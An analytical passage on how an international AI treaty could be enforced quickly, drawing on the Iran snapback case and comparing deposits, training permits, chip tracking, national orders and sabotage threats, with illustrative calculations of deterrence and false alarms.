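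The opponents could still block monitoring of the restored sanctions. The sanctions provided for a panel of experts to report violations, but the Council has to appoint the experts by consensus and never did. In September 2026, Russia and China opposed reviving the committee that oversees the sanctions, a day after the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had voted to refer Iran to the Council (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). A week later, they vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate (Nichols 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). Russia maintained that the 2015 resolution had expired in October 2025 and that the Council had finished with the subject (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). Blocked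 appointments have also disabled the WTO's Appellate Body.

The response to Iran's breaches also took far longer than snapback's thirty days. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits after the United States left in 2018. The Europeans started the joint commission stage in January 2020, suspended it, and did not notify the Council until August 2025, less than two months before their right to do so expired. By then, Iran had enriched uranium to 60 percent purity. The deal allowed 3.67 percent, and a weapon needs about 90 percent.

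To deter a breach, a sanction that arrives after 30 days must be about 1.3 times the gain, using the earlier inputs, which include the growing chance that sanctions can no longer affect the violator. A sanction that arrives 5.7 years after the breach, roughly the time from January 2020 to the sanctions' return, must be about 29 times the gain. A government that expects its partners to hesitate will plan on a delay closer to the second.

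One reason to hesitate is that snapback restores every sanction at once, which leaves the complainants with little more to threaten. A treaty could let them restore a small part of the sanctions first. The Council had years of sanctions against Iran to restore, but it has never imposed any on the United States or China over AI, so an AI treaty would have none to bring back. Its members could instead give one another benefits, such as easier trade in chips, that would lapse 30 days after a complaint unless the members voted to continue them.

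### Deposits that a violator forfeits

A fine imposed after a race may be impossible to collect. A deposit, or bond, avoids that problem because the government pays it in advance. Members could pay into an account in a neutral country when they joined, get the money back with interest after some years of compliance, and lose it if they broke the rules.

In the earlier example with a 6.5-year delay, a sanction had to be about 46 times the gain, mostly because the violator would probably be beyond reach by the time the sanction fell due. If a deposit removed that risk completely and earned enough interest to offset the discount rate, it would need to be only about 3.3 times the gain. That is the best case, because a government that dominated its rivals might take the money back by force or not miss it.

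The remaining multiple comes from the 80 percent chance of a penalty and the chance that the leaders leave office first. Faster forfeiture would therefore still help, and how fast it can happen depends on who can order it. If it requires a ruling, the government could not lose its deposit for years. If a complaint is enough, a rival could drain the deposit with false complaints, especially if the complainant received the money. A compromise would be to pay members the interest every three months and stop the payments as soon as inspectors issued a formal warning. On a deposit of $100 billion at 5 percent, a warning would cost a government about $1.25 billion a quarter while its leaders were still in office. The government would get the money back if the inspectors had been wrong.

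Once a government has forfeited its deposit, the deposit no longer gives it a reason to stop. The treaty can require it to pay in again, but that payment would also have to be collected. In the 1981 agreement that ended the Tehran hostage crisis, for example, Iran agreed to put $1 billion of its released assets into a security account at a Dutch bank, to pay American claimants who won their cases against it. Iran was to top up the account whenever the balance fell below $500 million. It stopped doing so in the early 1990s, and in 2000 the tribunal handling the claims found it in breach.

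If a government forfeited its deposit in installments, it would still have some reason to stop a breach after the first penalty. Suppose it loses $10 billion of a $100 billion deposit for each month that the breach continues. Stopping after three months would save it $70 billion, but a forbidden training run that takes 90 days would cost it only about $30 billion in penalties. Installments therefore make a short violation cheaper than it would be if the government lost the whole deposit at once. A larger first installment would reduce this problem without removing it.

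The size of the required deposit limits this approach. Even if forfeiture took only 30 days, a government that valued a decisive AI capability at $1 trillion would have to deposit about $1.3 trillion for the threat of losing it to deter a breach. Governments may also be wary of keeping large sums where others can seize them. Within days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Russia continued the invasion, and other governments learned that their foreign assets could be frozen too. Deposits look more practical for companies, which measure the gain from a breach in money, than for governments that fear for their survival.

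### Permission before training

A WTO defendant gains from delay because it keeps its measure in place while the case lasts. If a developer needs permission before it starts training, delay hurts the developer instead.

Scher and colleagues would use this rule for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of their draft on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the procedure in detail. Before each run, a government would send an international agency the training code and an estimate of the number of operations. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the run could go ahead, but the agency could extend that period as often as it liked. It could also inspect the model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities.

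The agency's strongest power would apply when it could not verify that a group of chips was doing only permitted work. The owner would then have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. This draft would therefore place the burden of uncertainty on the owner, whereas at the WTO it falls on the complainant, who must prove its case before anything happens.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a similar power under what it calls a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Auditors would examine any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, along with the developer's security and management. A network of government AI safety institutes could then pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. Such a pause could start quickly because the institutes would already be examining the project.

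The examination is the weak point because small changes in a test's wording can change a model's score, nobody can anticipate every way a model might cause harm, and Britain's institute has acknowledged that tests cannot certify a model as safe. The institutes would therefore make mistakes, and the kind of mistake would depend on who bears the burden of proof. *International Agreements on AI Safety* contrasts two views. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety, which would stop many harmless projects while the tests remain this poor. Luca Righetti assumes that officials will have to show that a model is dangerous, and recommends designing tests convincing enough to do that. Under this approach, a dangerous model could go ahead because nobody had yet devised the right test.

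### Controlling the supply of chips

A government could evade the permission requirement by training in secret, so the draft treaty also controls the chips. In the version from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, members have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared facilities. They update a register of these chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. The agency tracks new chips from the factory to the data center. Countries outside the treaty normally cannot buy AI chips or the machines that make them.

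AI chip production depends on a few suppliers that a violator could not easily replace if they stopped deliveries. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

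But stopping deliveries does not affect chips a country already has. Scher and colleagues accept this weakness so that people can keep using today's AI. If the treaty destroyed existing chips and dismantled the industry behind them, a country that wanted to cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild. With the chips still in place, a government could break out of the treaty much faster. To reduce this danger, the book's version requires a government that wants to leave to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its large groups of chips. Canada, by contrast, could leave the Kyoto Protocol without giving up anything.

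A government planning to cheat might also hide some chips before the inspectors arrived. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a secret site could hold about 10,000 H100-equivalents before others would notice it, if nobody tried to disguise it. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and has large cooling equipment that satellites can see, while smaller sites look like ordinary buildings.

The table combines their findings with a calculation of how long each site would take to perform 10²⁴ operations, the threshold at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second, and the calculation assumes that the chips run at half that speed.

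| Size of site, in H100-equivalents | Power | What others could see | Time for 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | A very large facility that is hard to conceal | 6 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers on a fairly small building | 2.3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those of a hotel or hospital | 23 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 months |

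A site with 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could exceed the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three weeks. A site with 10,000 chips could perform about 4 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, 40 times the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that deliberate concealment could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and a site with 100,000 chips could perform about 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Detection from outside would therefore give reasonable protection to a limit of 10²⁷, which two of the proposals they review would set, but little to the draft's limit.

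The stricter limit depends on knowing where the chips are before anyone can hide them. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. If inspectors found those and tracked every new chip, satellites would matter much less.

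These estimates are rough. The figure of 10,000 depends on one public study, in which a computer program recognized every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, two years from now a run of 10²⁷ operations would achieve what takes about 9 × 10²⁷ today, so the limit that is easier to enforce would soon allow much more dangerous models.

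### What the draft treaty allows before a dispute is settled

Under the draft's dispute clause, any member may raise a concern about another. The other government must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, an Executive Council can investigate. If the Council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend forceful measures.

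The Council has no deadline of its own, however. It can send inspectors to a suspected site, and the host government must let them in within 24 hours. But in the version by Scher and colleagues, the Council must approve each inspection by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, and the clause makes no exception for a government under suspicion, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The book's version avoids this by having 15 members decide by majority.

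A separate clause lets members act without the Council. If a government has "credible evidence" that another state or group is developing superintelligence, or is about to, it may take what the draft calls protective actions. These include cyber sabotage of the project, seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware. These actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the government should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

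As soon as security permits, the government must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action afterward, and if it finds the action unjustified, it can use the same measures against that government. Countries outside the treaty, including any that have left, remain possible targets.

Under this power, a government could decide, act and answer for it later, whereas the WTO bans unilateral judgment. Scher and colleagues hope that the five-day procedure would be fast enough for members to wait for a ruling, but they accept that no treaty can stop a government from doing what it thinks its security requires. They argue that writing the power down makes the threat clearer and allows the treaty to set limits on it.

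Those limits would protect some countries better than others. A council led by the United States and China could easily condemn an unjustified attack by a small country, but would have much more trouble condemning one by either of its leaders.

### An order within one country

A national government with authority over a company can act faster than any of these treaty bodies. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. A government that received a WTO complaint on June 12 would have had until July 12 to begin talks.

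The speed came from the government's existing legal power over an American company, which had much to lose by disobeying. An AI treaty could use the same kind of power by requiring each member to issue such an order as soon as an international agency asked. The order would not have to wait for foreign judges, and the agency would not need its own police.

Taking a model off the market leaves the developer with the weights and everything it learned from training. To slow a race, an order would also have to cover research and internal use. No government is likely to issue such an order against a project that it runs or sees as vital to winning.

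The case also shows how such a power can grow. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework for government access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) nevertheless describes the result as licensing in practice. Officials who can stop a product before a court reviews the case can make a serious mistake just as quickly, or favor one company over another. Foreign governments would worry about this even more if their own access to AI depended on those officials' decisions.

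### Threatening to disrupt a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state trying to dominate the others through AI should expect them to sabotage the attempt, and that this expectation could keep every state from trying. The paper compares this threat, which needs no treaty, to nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

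Unlike a sanction, such a threat lowers the expected gain from a breach by reducing the chance that the project succeeds. If a government saw a 50 percent chance that rivals would ruin its project, an expected gain of $1 trillion would fall to $500 billion. Since the rivals would act before the project finished, they would not have to punish a state that was already beyond their reach. This is the only one of the four designs that could work against a government that cares about nothing except winning.

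A rival could act without anyone's approval as soon as it had good intelligence. This freedom is also a risk, because much of the work that leads to a dangerous system looks like ordinary AI development, and a government that feared being too late would be tempted to act on weak evidence. The target might be a nuclear power that saw the attack as the start of a war. The draft treaty's promise not to retaliate would be hardest to keep in that situation.

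Efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program damaged it but also left other governments knowing much less about what remained. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer weapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel, which destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States followed nine days later. Iran's parliament then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors lost access to the sites. By late September, according to France's delegate at the United Nations, nobody outside Iran could say where 450 kilograms of its enriched uranium were.

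An AI project might be harder to set back for long, because its developers could keep copies of the weights in many places and would remember what they had learned. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States and China both have them, so an attack by one on the other could turn out very differently.

### False alarms and refusals to join

When violations are rare, a larger share of fast measures will be mistaken. Suppose inspectors watch 1,000 computing sites, of which 10 are breaking the rules. Their warning system catches 90 percent of violators and wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent sites, producing nine correct alarms and about 50 false ones. If every alarm triggered a sanction, about 85 percent of the sanctions would fall on innocent sites.

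A second, independent check with the same error rates would leave about eight correct alarms and two or three false ones. If it took only the five days that Scher and colleagues allow for an explanation, it would be well worth the delay. Under a treaty, the first alarm could trigger a step that is easy to reverse, such as an order to preserve records and admit inspectors. Forfeiture of deposits and chip cut-offs could be reserved for alarms that the second check confirmed. Military force would need far better evidence, since nobody can reverse it.

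Mistakes also affect who joins. A simple model posted online in August 2026 shows how. Its author has no formal training in game theory, and its numbers are only illustrative, but the algebra is easy to check. A developer can join an agreement and obey it, join and secretly cheat, or stay out. The fine for cheating, F, has to fall between two limits:

(G + C − H) ÷ (P − E) < F < (V − C) ÷ E

V is the value of membership and C is the cost of obeying the rules. G is the extra gain from cheating and H is the cost of hiding it. P is the chance that a cheat pays the fine, and E is the chance that an honest member pays it by mistake. Cheating is better than obeying if the fine is below the lower limit, and an honest developer would rather stay out if it is above the upper limit.

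In the model's main example, V is 0.48, C is 0.20, G is 0.35 and H is 0.10, in units such as billions of euros. If cheats pay the fine half the time and honest members pay it 6 percent of the time (E), a fine between about 1.0 and 4.7 deters cheating and keeps honest developers in. If E rises to 10 percent, the range shrinks to between 1.1 and 2.8. At about 19 percent, no fine does both. A faster procedure that fined honest members that often would therefore fail, even if it caught as many cheats as the current one.

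The model leaves out delay, but the earlier figures can be used to add it. After a 6.5-year delay, nine out of ten violators were beyond reach. If the same were true here, a violator's chance of paying a fine would fall from 50 to 5 percent, which is less than an honest member's 6 percent chance of paying one by mistake. No fine would then make honesty the better choice. After 30 days, only about 3 percent of violators would be beyond reach, and the lower limit would hardly change. Some extra mistakes are therefore acceptable in exchange for speed, as long as they stay well below the level at which honest members would leave the treaty.

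Membership is also more valuable when more developers belong. In the main example, with a fine of 1.46, a developer gains from joining only if the agreement covers more than 36 percent of the world's relevant AI capacity. Higher fines raise that threshold, so an agreement with a strict penalty is harder to start with a small group.

Putting those who stay outside the agreement at a disadvantage would help. If a developer without access to the members' chips lost 0.2, the upper limit on the fine would rise from 4.7 to 8. Scher and colleagues' draft would put similar pressure on governments by denying nonmembers chips and leaving them open to protective actions. That might bring in most countries, but the United States and China have the most AI capacity and the least to fear from such pressure, so they would need other reasons to join.
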